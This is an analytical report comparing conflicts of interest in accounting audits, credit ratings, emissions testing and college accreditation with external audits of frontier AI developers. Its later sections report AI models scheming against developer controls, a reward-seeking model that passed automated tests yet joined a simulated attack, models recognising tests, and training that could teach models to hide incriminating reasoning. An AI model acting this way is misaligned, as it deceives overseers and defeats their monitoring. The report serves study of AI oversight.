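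The accounting profession, however, believes auditors can achieve enough independence for users to rely on them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. The paper also quotes the US accountants' code of ethics, which requires members to be free of conflicts of interest. In 2000, a representative of the profession told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He may well have meant it, but if Moore and colleagues are right, we can learn very little from a sincere denial, or from the absence of the kind of incriminating email that the commissioners looked for that year.

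*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the idea on 139 working auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read the same five invented cases, in which a company had accounted for something in a way that the rules neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbade. Half the auditors were told that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for a potential outside investor.

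Auditors "hired" by the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. A gap that large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. The auditors' own estimates of the correct figures differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Eight percentage points is a large effect for one line of instructions, given that no money changed hands and nobody expected to meet the client. The auditors also had reason to be on guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal. But the cases had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show which group was closer to the truth, and the investor's auditors may have been too harsh. The researchers also chose unusually ambiguous cases,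 while many items in an ordinary set of accounts are less ambiguous. AI audits have few agreed standards, so they probably resemble the experiment more than ordinary accounting does.

A further experiment was meant to isolate the effect of money. It used 112 paid volunteers, who were not auditors, in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They negotiated the sale of a company that a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. Afterwards, each adviser gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, with a cash bonus for coming close to the panel's figure. Sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

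Some advisers received a flat fee, some received a share of the client's gains, and some could hope for further work if the client was pleased. The pay scheme made no significant difference to their private estimates, and even advisers on a flat fee leaned towards their clients. The experiment had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect and does not rule out bias from pay. But it suggests that a fixed fee would not be enough to make an AI auditor neutral if the auditor still thinks of the developer as its client.

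According to Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), a critic, Nelson, did not think such evidence justified reform and wanted to trust the profession and collect more data first. They replied, in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson had reason to want more data, since the original "moral seduction" paper concedes that the evidence of harm from clients' power to hire and fire auditors is only indirect. Better evidence comes from other trades, where researchers could observe the same kind of assessor under different arrangements.

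### When Standard and Poor's changed who paid

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies whose bonds it rated, in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

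*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P did. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. This rise cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, worth about $51,000 a year in 1974.

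Using Moody's as a benchmark makes this comparison unusually good, because Moody's ratings should also have risen if the economy had simply become safer for lenders. In the published version of *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012), S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where the agency had more to gain, or lower credit quality, where the issuer wanted more help.

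Higher ratings can still be accurate, and S&P's might have been too low before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that, after the change, agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting default relative to those paid by investors. According to the paper, the rise that Jiang and colleagues found is a sign of more informative ratings. The pattern across bonds could reflect either bias or better information, because the issuers with the most to gain from a good rating also had the most reason to give the agency useful information.

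The change of payer shifted the ratings in the new payer's favour, but it may also have made them more accurate. AI audits could involve the same trade-off. A developer may show an auditor it hired things it would never show an uninvited one, and this extra information might improve the audit more than the loss of detachment harms it. That is a reason to secure auditors' access by some other means before ending payment by developers.

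Charging a report's readers can also bias it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that rating agencies paid by investors bias their ratings to suit the investments their clients already hold. The bias was weaker for companies with more sophisticated investors, who could presumably detect it.

### What competition did to vehicle tests

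In New York, private garages test cars' emissions on the state's behalf. The state fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests, carried out by 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

They found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. This is close to a real measurement of *q*. The test itself cost the driver $11 or $27, depending on the area, but most stations also repair cars, and a loyal customer's repairs could bring in thousands of dollars a year. A station that failed a car therefore mainly risked losing the owner's other business, as in the last row of the table above.

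Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so this is roughly one car in every hundred that ought to fail. A difference this small could have other causes, but Bennett and colleagues tested several of them:

- Stations that served only their own fleets, and had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when competitors were nearby.
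- The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and almost vanished in newer ones.
- It was close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to shop around.
- New stations, which badly needed customers, reacted more strongly to competition than established ones.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) gives a persuasive explanation for the small effect in New York, which already had so many stations that leniency was common and one more made little difference. The effect was larger in Chile, where about half of the local markets studied had a single testing company and the government decided when a competitor could enter. Across more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, a competitor's arrival raised the pass rate at existing stations by nearly ten percentage points. The pass rate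 for emissions alone rose about five points from 90%, so stations rejected only about half as many polluting cars as before. The increase was largest where a monopoly ended. Air pollution rose by about 20% in markets that gained a competitor, so the extra passes were not just a correction of overly strict testing.

This is a problem for the IVO proposals, whose supporters expect competition among private verifiers to keep standards high. Competition improves a service for whoever chooses the supplier. In vehicle emissions testing, drivers choose the garage and mostly want to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice.

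The comparison between emissions tests and AI audits has limits. A driver gains almost nothing from learning that the car pollutes, whereas a developer that wants to know what is wrong will hire a strict auditor. But a customer may not be able to tell whether a clean report came from such a developer. Pass rates also don't separate the effect of payment from the effect of choice, since drivers control both. An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, India, which changed how auditors were appointed and paid, comes closer to separating them.

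### Accreditors' dues and the freedom to switch

US accreditors depend on dues and fees from colleges, but a college has less control over the money than a developer has over an individual contract. The accreditor sets the dues, so a college that resents a critical review can't easily cut them, though it can leave if another accreditor will take it. Federal rules also try to keep other interests from influencing the dues. ACE's *The U.S. Department of Education’s Proposal on Accreditation* (2026), a summary by a national association of colleges, describes a requirement that accreditors set their dues and budgets without review by any related trade association and keep their dues separate from that association's.

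Until July 2020, US federal rules tied each regional college accreditor to a cluster of neighbouring states, so a college had only one regional accreditor available to it. The Department of Education then let accreditors choose which states to work in, and colleges could choose among them. *Looking for a New Accreditor* (March 2022), published by NAICU, an association of private colleges, reported that five New York colleges were among the first to look outside their region.

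The Department of Education closely reviewed colleges' changes of accreditor until May 2025, when it made its review less rigorous, according to AACRAO's *Department of Education Relaxes Accreditation Change Rules, Raising Quality Concerns* (2025). New America, a Washington think tank, objected in *Trump's Accreditation Guidance Sidesteps Core Higher Ed Safeguards* (2025) that a college under scrutiny could now shop for another accreditor and keep its federal money.

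The rules that negotiators agreed in spring 2026 address this objection, at least on paper. A college that wants to switch must hand over the records of its existing accreditation and give a reasonable cause. The Department will accept the cause unless the college is trying to evade the law, avoid enforcement by its accreditor or do something similar. The college must announce the change publicly within ten business days of gaining the new accreditor. But the Department may not discourage a college from seeking a particular accreditor or delay its federal aid because it has switched. Spitalniak reports that the final rule largely kept the negotiated language. The rule also lets new accreditors apply for recognition without first completing two years of activity.

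Much depends on how the Department judges motives, because a college in trouble will usually have a respectable reason for its choice of accreditor. Some of these reasons are real. *So You Want to Be an Accreditor*, from Third Way, another think tank, gives the example of a small liberal arts college that wants an accreditor with specialist reviewers. It also warns that colleges with poor results may be drawn to any new accreditor with lower standards. As a precedent, it cites Corinthian Colleges, a chain accredited by ACICS that collected federal aid while leaving students with worthless credentials. The Department has since ended its recognition of ACICS. The case shows how much damage a lax accreditor can do, but it doesn't show that Corinthian chose ACICS because it was lax.

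Colleges are free to choose their accreditor, and state university systems are now using that freedom. *College Accreditation Rule Finalized* (Henderson, 2026) reports that public university systems in Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and other states say they will move to a new accreditor backed by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Most accreditors could withstand the loss of one college, but a state system takes many colleges with it when it leaves. The system therefore has bargaining power that its members never had separately, and its accreditor is closer to the position of an AI auditor with a handful of clients.

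The older accreditors have begun to behave like businesses with competitors. CHEA's *SACSCOC Changes Name* (2026) reported that the Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges now operates as the Commission on Colleges and Universities, a name the accreditor says better reflects its national and international reach. It has also proposed cutting its standards from 73 to 31, according to Sacred Thoughts' blog post *Constant and Rapid Change Within Higher Education* (2026), which connects such changes with the wish to keep colleges and attract new ones. That may be the reason, but many of the 73 may have overlapped, and the Department has been pressing accreditors to reduce paperwork. The number of standards is weak evidence of how strictly an accreditor applies them.

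There are not yet figures for colleges comparable to the Chilean pass rates. But regional accreditors had near-monopolies for decades and still renewed almost every college, so a lack of competition was not enough to make them strict. A Chilean testing station with no competitor has little reason to pass a dirty car. Accreditors had other reasons to be lenient, because colleges helped govern them and expulsion would often have closed a college. Preventing developers from shopping for AI auditors would therefore remove one source of leniency but could leave others.

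### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

The standard reply is that auditors sell their credibility, so a firm that signs false reports would make its signature worthless, and no single client is worth that. In the model's terms, *L* is the value of the whole firm. This reply is serious, and critics of paid ratings partly accept its logic. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) sets out the argument that payment by issuers distorts ratings to the extent that fear of penalties or a lost reputation fails to deter the raters.

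Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had many clients and a famous name to lose, but that did not stop it from approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that later had to revise its profits down by $650 million and went bankrupt. A court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm shut down. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

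The partners on the Enron account may have had their own incentives, but the record suggests that Andersen would not have stopped them had it known. The firm had an internal group responsible for holding its auditors to high standards, and its most senior people overruled that group's recommendations on the Enron account, as Moore and colleagues recount in their 2006 paper. Before Enron, another Andersen client, Waste Management, had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and regulators found that Andersen had helped to hide the true figures. The firm survived that scandal and went on auditing large companies, so its leaders could reasonably have concluded that being caught would cost it a lot of money but not put it out of business.

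Timing probably mattered as well. The loss of a big client is immediate and falls on people who know one another, while exposure is uncertain and may come years later. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a smaller, certain one.

Andersen is still a single case, and it is famous because it went so badly. Audits in which a partner refused to sign to protect the firm's reputation are rarely written about. If reputation restrains auditors, larger firms should resist clients better because they have more reputation at stake, but the studies that Moore and colleagues review disagree about whether they do. Reputation seems to restrain auditors to some degree, but it failed at Andersen, where it should have been strong.

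It also matters who an auditor wants a good reputation with. In Chile, pass rates at existing vehicle inspection stations began to rise at least two quarters before a new competitor opened. Barahona and colleagues suggest that the stations were building a reputation for easy passes among the drivers they would soon have to compete for. Similarly, the developers who hire an AI auditor can tell each other how difficult it was to work with, while the customers and officials who rely on its reports seldom learn whether a favorable one was deserved.

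The threat of a ruined reputation may not deter an auditor much if no one else can take its place. Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, and if a regulator brought down another, the biggest companies would have only three to choose from. Even fewer organisations can audit a frontier AI developer, so a government might hesitate to close even a bad one, and the auditor would know this.

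## How much auditors depend on the developer's own account

An auditor with no financial interest in the result can still sign a false report if it sees only what the assessed party chose to show it. College accreditation has this problem by design, because the college writes the self-study that reviewers read before they visit.

### What the self-study does to a review

United States University in California had a follow-up visit from its accreditor, WSCUC, in February 2025. For the visit, university staff wrote the *WSCUC Special Visit Report* (United States University, 2025), which described what had changed since the last visit in March 2022, responded to six requirements WSCUC had set, and raised some other issues. The team then came for four days. Its report (WSCUC, 2025) lists five reviewers from other colleges, including a provost and a chief financial officer, with a WSCUC vice-president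 as liaison.

The accreditor chose six of the topics in this case, which limited what the university could avoid. In a full review, the college picks the evidence for every standard. Full reviews can also be up to ten years apart, so a flattering self-study can go uncorrected for a long time.

Accreditors have good reasons to rely on a college's self-study. Five visitors can't find out in four days how well a hundred courses work, but the people who teach them already know. Writing the self-study may also force a college to face problems it had been ignoring. The process is cheap, because the college's staff gather the evidence and volunteers who know the work read it. DEAC, which accredits distance-learning colleges, bases its process on the judgement of people who work in higher education, according to its *Chair's Report Template* (2025). Its evaluators also meet the college's outside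 accountants, who can supply some evidence that the college did not write.

But the self-study is supposed to both find the college's faults and win approval, and these purposes conflict. A college can improve its chances of approval without writing anything false, by choosing which examples to include. Suppose ten of a college's 200 courses are dreadful. Reviewers who pick 20 courses at random have about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If the college picks the 20 instead, it may leave out all ten.

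Federal rules therefore require accreditors to analyse the self-study themselves, along with other evidence. The U.S. Department of Education (2021) found that ACICS, the accreditor that had approved Corinthian Colleges, could not show it had done so for one applicant, San Diego University for Integrative Studies. Members of the public had sent ACICS extensive comments criticising the university. ACICS fairly asked the university to respond and received a long reply, but had no record of analysing the comments or the reply. ACICS pointed out that it never accredited the university and the application never got past the preliminary stage.

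### Reagan National University

Reagan National University, a college in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, had about 50 students when it applied to ACICS for accreditation in 2016. The application form asked whether it was already accredited, and the college wrongly answered yes. ACICS said that someone may have misread a menu, and that it easily learned the truth from conversations and other accreditors' directories. The Department of Education thought ACICS should have checked the answer promptly and recorded the result.

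Five evaluators visited the college for two days in February 2017 and found 16 failures to meet ACICS's standards. One was that the college's "distance education" was closer to independent study. ACICS postponed its decision twice while the college sent in more evidence, then accredited it in December 2017 with some failures still unresolved. A second team of five visited for two days in October 2019. According to ACICS, they watched classes, talked to teachers and students, and went through the files. They found 28 failures at the college, which by then had 70 students. In December, ACICS ordered the college to show by April why it should keep its accreditation.

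USA Today and a local newspaper, the Argus Leader, investigated the college first. An Argus Leader reporter went to the college's addresses on 29 January and 12 February 2020. Law & Crime's *DeVos Allowed Group to Accredit College* summarises what the newspapers found. One office was locked and dark. Another was nearly empty, and workers were remodelling it for a possible new tenant. That space had been on the market since August 2019, two months before ACICS's team reported seeing classes. The newspapers also contacted seven teachers listed on the college's website, and four of them said they taught at other colleges and had never worked for this one.

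After a reporter contacted it, ACICS sent someone to visit the campus unannounced, and the visitor found it apparently abandoned. The college gave up its accreditation the same day. USA Today published the story on 15 February.

ACICS objected that the article implied the college had never existed, when its own team had met students there four months earlier. It added that the college had never taken part in federal student aid, and that no rule required accreditors to check between regular contacts whether a college had closed. The students may well have been real, and the college may have closed soon after the visit. ACICS's team had also noticed plenty of problems. But phone calls to listed teachers and an unannounced visit settled the matter. These checks cost very little and did not depend on the college's help.

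Reagan National University was tiny and barely functioning, so its case is weak evidence about ordinary colleges. ACICS's review of Virginia International University, which was allowed to teach more than half its material online, is a fairer test. Six evaluators and two ACICS staff spent two days there in January 2018. They looked at 17 online courses and judged the contact between teachers and students to be sufficient. Their only criticism of the online teaching was that the university lacked a plan for it. In August, the month ACICS renewed the university's accreditation, the state's higher education council made its own visit. It called the online programme "patently deficient" and reported rampant plagiarism, grade inflation and a lack of academic rigour.

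ACICS replied that different teams had applied different standards several months apart. That could explain some of the difference, but rampant plagiarism is unlikely to have begun since January. U.S. Department of Education staff had a better explanation. They found that the online teaching section of ACICS's report was mostly a checklist, with descriptions of matters such as login procedures and technical support. ACICS's evaluators had looked at the courses directly but mostly recorded whether procedures existed.

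### Where a false clean result can enter an AI audit

A developer's risk report serves much the same purpose as a self-study. The developer decides which risks to discuss and which of its test results to rely on. The developer can also be sincerely wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward-seeking Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment, yet the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who confirmed only that Anthropic had run the tests and reported them accurately would have endorsed the wrong conclusion.

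The developer picks which version of the model outsiders will test. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), this was often the final version, shortly before release. Developers use models internally long before then, and a model could do serious damage during that time. Problems can also appear and disappear during training. A developer's records might show that a worrying tendency rose sharply and then fell just as sharply, but an evaluator with only the final version would not know to ask why. The model may also recognise that someone is testing it.

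The developer then decides how much access auditors get. Charnock and colleagues found that most outside evaluations have used an API, which lets evaluators send inputs to the model and read its outputs. This can reveal a dangerous ability, but very little about which permissions the developer gives the model internally or what staff do when an alarm goes off. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but the outsiders would have trouble checking that the copy was accurate and up to date.

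Limited time is the easiest constraint on auditors to overlook. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that watches Anthropic's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face incident and spent six days on site at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

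If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, evaluators who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. They would need to read about 30,000 to raise the chance to 95%, and neither figure applies if the developer chooses the transcripts.

Auditors also rely on answers from the developer's staff, who may forget things, keep quiet to protect a colleague, or not know what another team has done. Auditors can improve the answers by writing the questions themselves. For a May 2026 report, METR sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies' answers included unpublished information. METR and Redwood Research asked OpenAI how it had put together the data they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first set had gaps.

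Relying on the developer's account can be a problem even when the developer doesn't lie. Charnock and colleagues propose a good rule for reducing this problem. The developer should give evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell them that reason. Evaluators would then choose the evidence, and the developer would have to justify withholding any of it.

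### The security objection

Developers have a serious reason to limit access, because a model's weights and training methods are worth stealing. If evaluators work remotely, the developer usually has to give them credentials that work over the internet. An attacker who breaks into an evaluator's network could use those credentials to steal the weights or tamper with the model, and a small nonprofit evaluator is unlikely to be as well defended as a frontier developer.

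Working on site removes some of this risk, because evaluators can use the developer's devices in its offices. But evaluators may also overhear a conversation about an unrelated product, or learn how engineers solve a problem and later take a job with a competitor. Developers can limit these risks by supervising evaluators, logging what they open and keeping them away from unrelated work.

Those precautions also let the developer see what the evaluators are interested in and whom they talk to. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that stop evaluators from leaking information and the developer from watching or influencing their tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried software of this kind, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, an evaluator often has to choose between weaker access and letting the developer watch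 its work.

An AI developer that invites evaluators in also takes a legal risk, because their findings may become evidence in a future lawsuit. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A competitor that keeps evaluators out avoids this risk. This is a reason to make audits compulsory for every frontier developer, but it doesn't justify hiding the findings of the developers that volunteer.

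### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor could report "we found no serious problems" after three weeks of sending prompts to one model or after three years of examining the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference. The levels use three terms for access to a model. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access includes everything, including the weights.

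| Level | Duration | Access | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents and key staff | Whether standard tests reveal dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
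| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Grey-box access, safety cases, decision records, past incidents and interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; whether staff followed policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, ongoing | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the auditors' monitoring or involves several parties |
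| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, inspections at short notice, and checks on computing hardware | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | Entirely new methods of evasion; tampering in the hardware supply chain |

The researchers estimate, very roughly, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the researchers thought developers and auditors could be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 could follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon.

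Auditors' reliance on the developer's account falls most between the second and third levels. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks decisions against the records, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it and that the areas it sampled are typical. An auditor can expect to catch most concealment only at AAL-3. A clean report at either of the two levels that looked feasible in early 2026 is therefore good evidence if the developer is honest but much weaker evidence if it is not, and the reader may not know whether it is honest.

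The engagements announced in November only partly match the levels in the scheme. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but that level also requires interviews across the company, and OpenAI restricts whom Apollo Research may talk to. Transluce's six-week engagement is closer in length to AAL-1, though Transluce will see some documents that belong to AAL-2.

### Testing specific claims

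Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a different way to avoid vague conclusions, which is for embedded evaluators to set out to verify or falsify particular safety claims. Apollo is concerned with scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and especially with models subverting developers' controls. According to Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the four questions its team is examining at OpenAI match four claims that every developer should be able to make with confidence.

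Each claim needs different evidence. To check that training gave the model no incentive for subversion, evaluators would have to look at the tasks and rewards used in training. Apollo Research calls this kind of study a training-run assessment. It can cover versions of the model saved during training, the data, the rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Evaluators already have a reason to look at Anthropic's training because, according to Charnock and colleagues, the company has said that its reviews missed some problematic training tasks and that it has not measured how well the reviews work.

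One recorded attempt would disprove the claim that the model never attempted subversion during internal use, but no number of clean transcripts can prove it. Clean transcripts support the claim only if the developer would have detected subversive reasoning, because an attempt that nobody could detect would also leave the records looking clean. An evaluator's report of finding no attempts is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds if the evaluator is unsure whether the developer would have detected one.

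Fixing the list of claims in advance improves on the self-study because the developer can't drop an awkward subject. But the developer still supplies most of the evidence. The list also covers only one kind of risk, so a model could pass on all four claims even if the company protects its weights badly.

### What evaluators gain and lose by working inside

Much of what an auditor needs to know is never written down. An engineer may know that colleagues routinely skip a step in the official procedure, and an evaluator working on site may find out. Evaluators on site can also compare documents with what people do, ask follow-up questions when an answer seems odd, and test safeguards in operation. During a three-week visit to Anthropic, METR found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's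 systems.

The same arrangement makes evaluators more dependent on the developer, which controls the building, the laptops and the accounts, and whose staff teach them how everything works. If evaluators lose their building passes, they also lose most of the value of several months spent learning one company's systems, whereas those who lose only API access can test another company's model the following week. Evaluators working on site therefore have more reason to avoid arguments with the developer, in addition to any friendships they form there.

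*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, was published six days after the September pledges. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees doing similar risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. It also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. Secure funding would help an evaluator keep operating after losing access to a developer, but it would not restore that access.

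### The dismissals at OpenAI

Private conversations with staff are useful only if staff are willing to have them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety.

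Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no further details. His is the only one of the three dismissals with a reported link to METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to a letter from the three to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's comments about the dismissals were discouraging staff from speaking openly about safety.

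OpenAI disputed this. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and did not say what the researchers had shared or with whom.

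Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share confidential information the evaluator doesn't need, and a company is entitled to object. But OpenAI may have enforced its rules more strictly because the information was embarrassing. The effect on the next evaluator may be similar either way. OpenAI staff know that a colleague says he lost his job over his contact with METR, and OpenAI has not said publicly what he did wrong. A cautious employee will probably say less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a rule on what staff may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

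## Shared membership and personal ties between assessors and assessed

College reviewers probably get candid answers more easily than AI evaluators do, because they hold the same jobs at other colleges as the people they interview. A visiting provost, for example, knows which subjects provosts tend to avoid. But reviewers may also excuse problems that an outsider would not, partly because their own colleges will be reviewed too.

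### Who judges a college

The commissioners who decide on a college's accreditation are mostly presidents, senior administrators and professors at other colleges. They typically serve for a few years while keeping their jobs, and at several of the older regional accreditors the member colleges elect them. Peer reviewers come from the same group of colleges. Every college comes up for review at least once a decade, so most of the people who judge a college can expect their peers to judge their own college in turn.

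Veterans Education Success found that college executives hold most of the seats on accreditors' boards. The Higher Education Act allows this. It requires only one member of the public for every six other members, so people from colleges can fill 24 seats on a board of 28.

The Department of Education's definition of a public member excludes a college's employees, board members, owners, shareholders and consultants if the accreditor has accredited the college or is considering it. It also excludes their spouses, parents, children and siblings. The definition covers only current positions, so a college president who retired last month could qualify unless the accreditor has a stricter rule.

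The Act also bars the board or chief executive of a related trade association from choosing the accreditor's board. This stops an association of colleges from running the accreditor directly. It does less to limit the colleges' own influence, because a college president can belong to the association and still be elected to the accreditor's board as an individual.

The Department requires accreditors to have "clear and effective controls" against conflicts of interest and leaves most of the detail on recusal to them. Accreditors commonly bar reviewers from assessing any college where they work, have recently worked or are applying for a job.

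### Reciprocity, shared assumptions and job prospects

People from an accreditor's member colleges might go easy on one another in the hope of similar treatment later, but a direct exchange of favours is unlikely among peer reviewers. Suppose an accreditor has 400 member colleges and picks five reviewers at random, each from a different college. The chance that a college you have just reviewed will supply one of the reviewers for yours is 5 in 399, or a little over 1%.

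Commissioners are in a different position because the same people vote on case after case. If 24 commissioners work at member colleges, serve three-year terms and have their colleges reviewed every eight years, about nine will see their own college come up for renewal during their term. Each of the nine sits out that vote, but the commissioners who do vote know that their own colleges may be reviewed later, and that any demanding standard they set will apply to those colleges too.

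People who share a profession also tend to regard the same things as normal. If most colleges in a region give top grades to half their students, a reviewer from one of them may not see this as a fault. This doesn't involve self-interest, and recusal doesn't help because the replacement would probably take the same view. The shared view may also be correct, which makes the effect hard to measure.

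A reviewer may also hope to work for the organisation under review. This is a fairly weak influence on a dean reviewing another college, who could apply to hundreds of others. It is probably much stronger in AI, where only a few companies build the most capable models and they can pay far more than a nonprofit evaluator. Reciprocity is weaker in AI, since developers don't normally review their evaluators in return.

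### What peers know that outsiders don't

Defenders of peer review say that few outsiders know enough to act as assessors. A retired judge, for example, can see that a college's laboratory is locked, but not whether its chemistry course prepares students to be chemists.

The ACICS cases are evidence against a strong version of this defence. The reporters who investigated Reagan National University needed no academic expertise. The state council that faulted Virginia International University's online courses evidently had enough expertise to do so, even though the colleges did not govern it. However, both cases involve a single, unusually poor accreditor, and ACICS's peer reviewers did find 28 failures at Reagan National.

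The defence is stronger in AI. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on its models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of what it writes. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that this might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. An auditor without technical knowledge would probably not have asked the question or seen why the first answer needed checking.

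Other faults are easier to find. METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Any careful person with the survey data could have caught that. An audit team therefore needs some people who understand how developers train models, but not every member has to.

### The argument over METR

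METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges quotes this disclosure as evidence that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it.

The essay compares METR's staff with accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges wants similar limits on the managers who control an accountant's career, and thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic altogether. One of the essay's examples is Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, where several prominent METR employees once held senior jobs. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

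Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation ended. That timing is a good answer to concerns about the investigation itself, provided nobody had raised the board seat with him earlier. The investigator would still have to stay out of later assessments of OpenAI.

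Gyges shows that METR has many ties to Anthropic, but not which of the people who wrote a particular review had them. This matters because accountants' rules are strictest for those who carry out or supervise the audit. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. This would cost little compared with the audits themselves, and both sides would have to guess much less.

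The best reply to Gyges is that METR has published criticism that evaluators who only wanted to please their friends would not have published. METR's 2025 review listed three significant and nine minor problems with Anthropic's report on sabotage, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR prepared an updated review but kept the original available and recommended that people read it. METR's *Updates* page also lists an October exercise in which two researchers, one from METR, found new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents.

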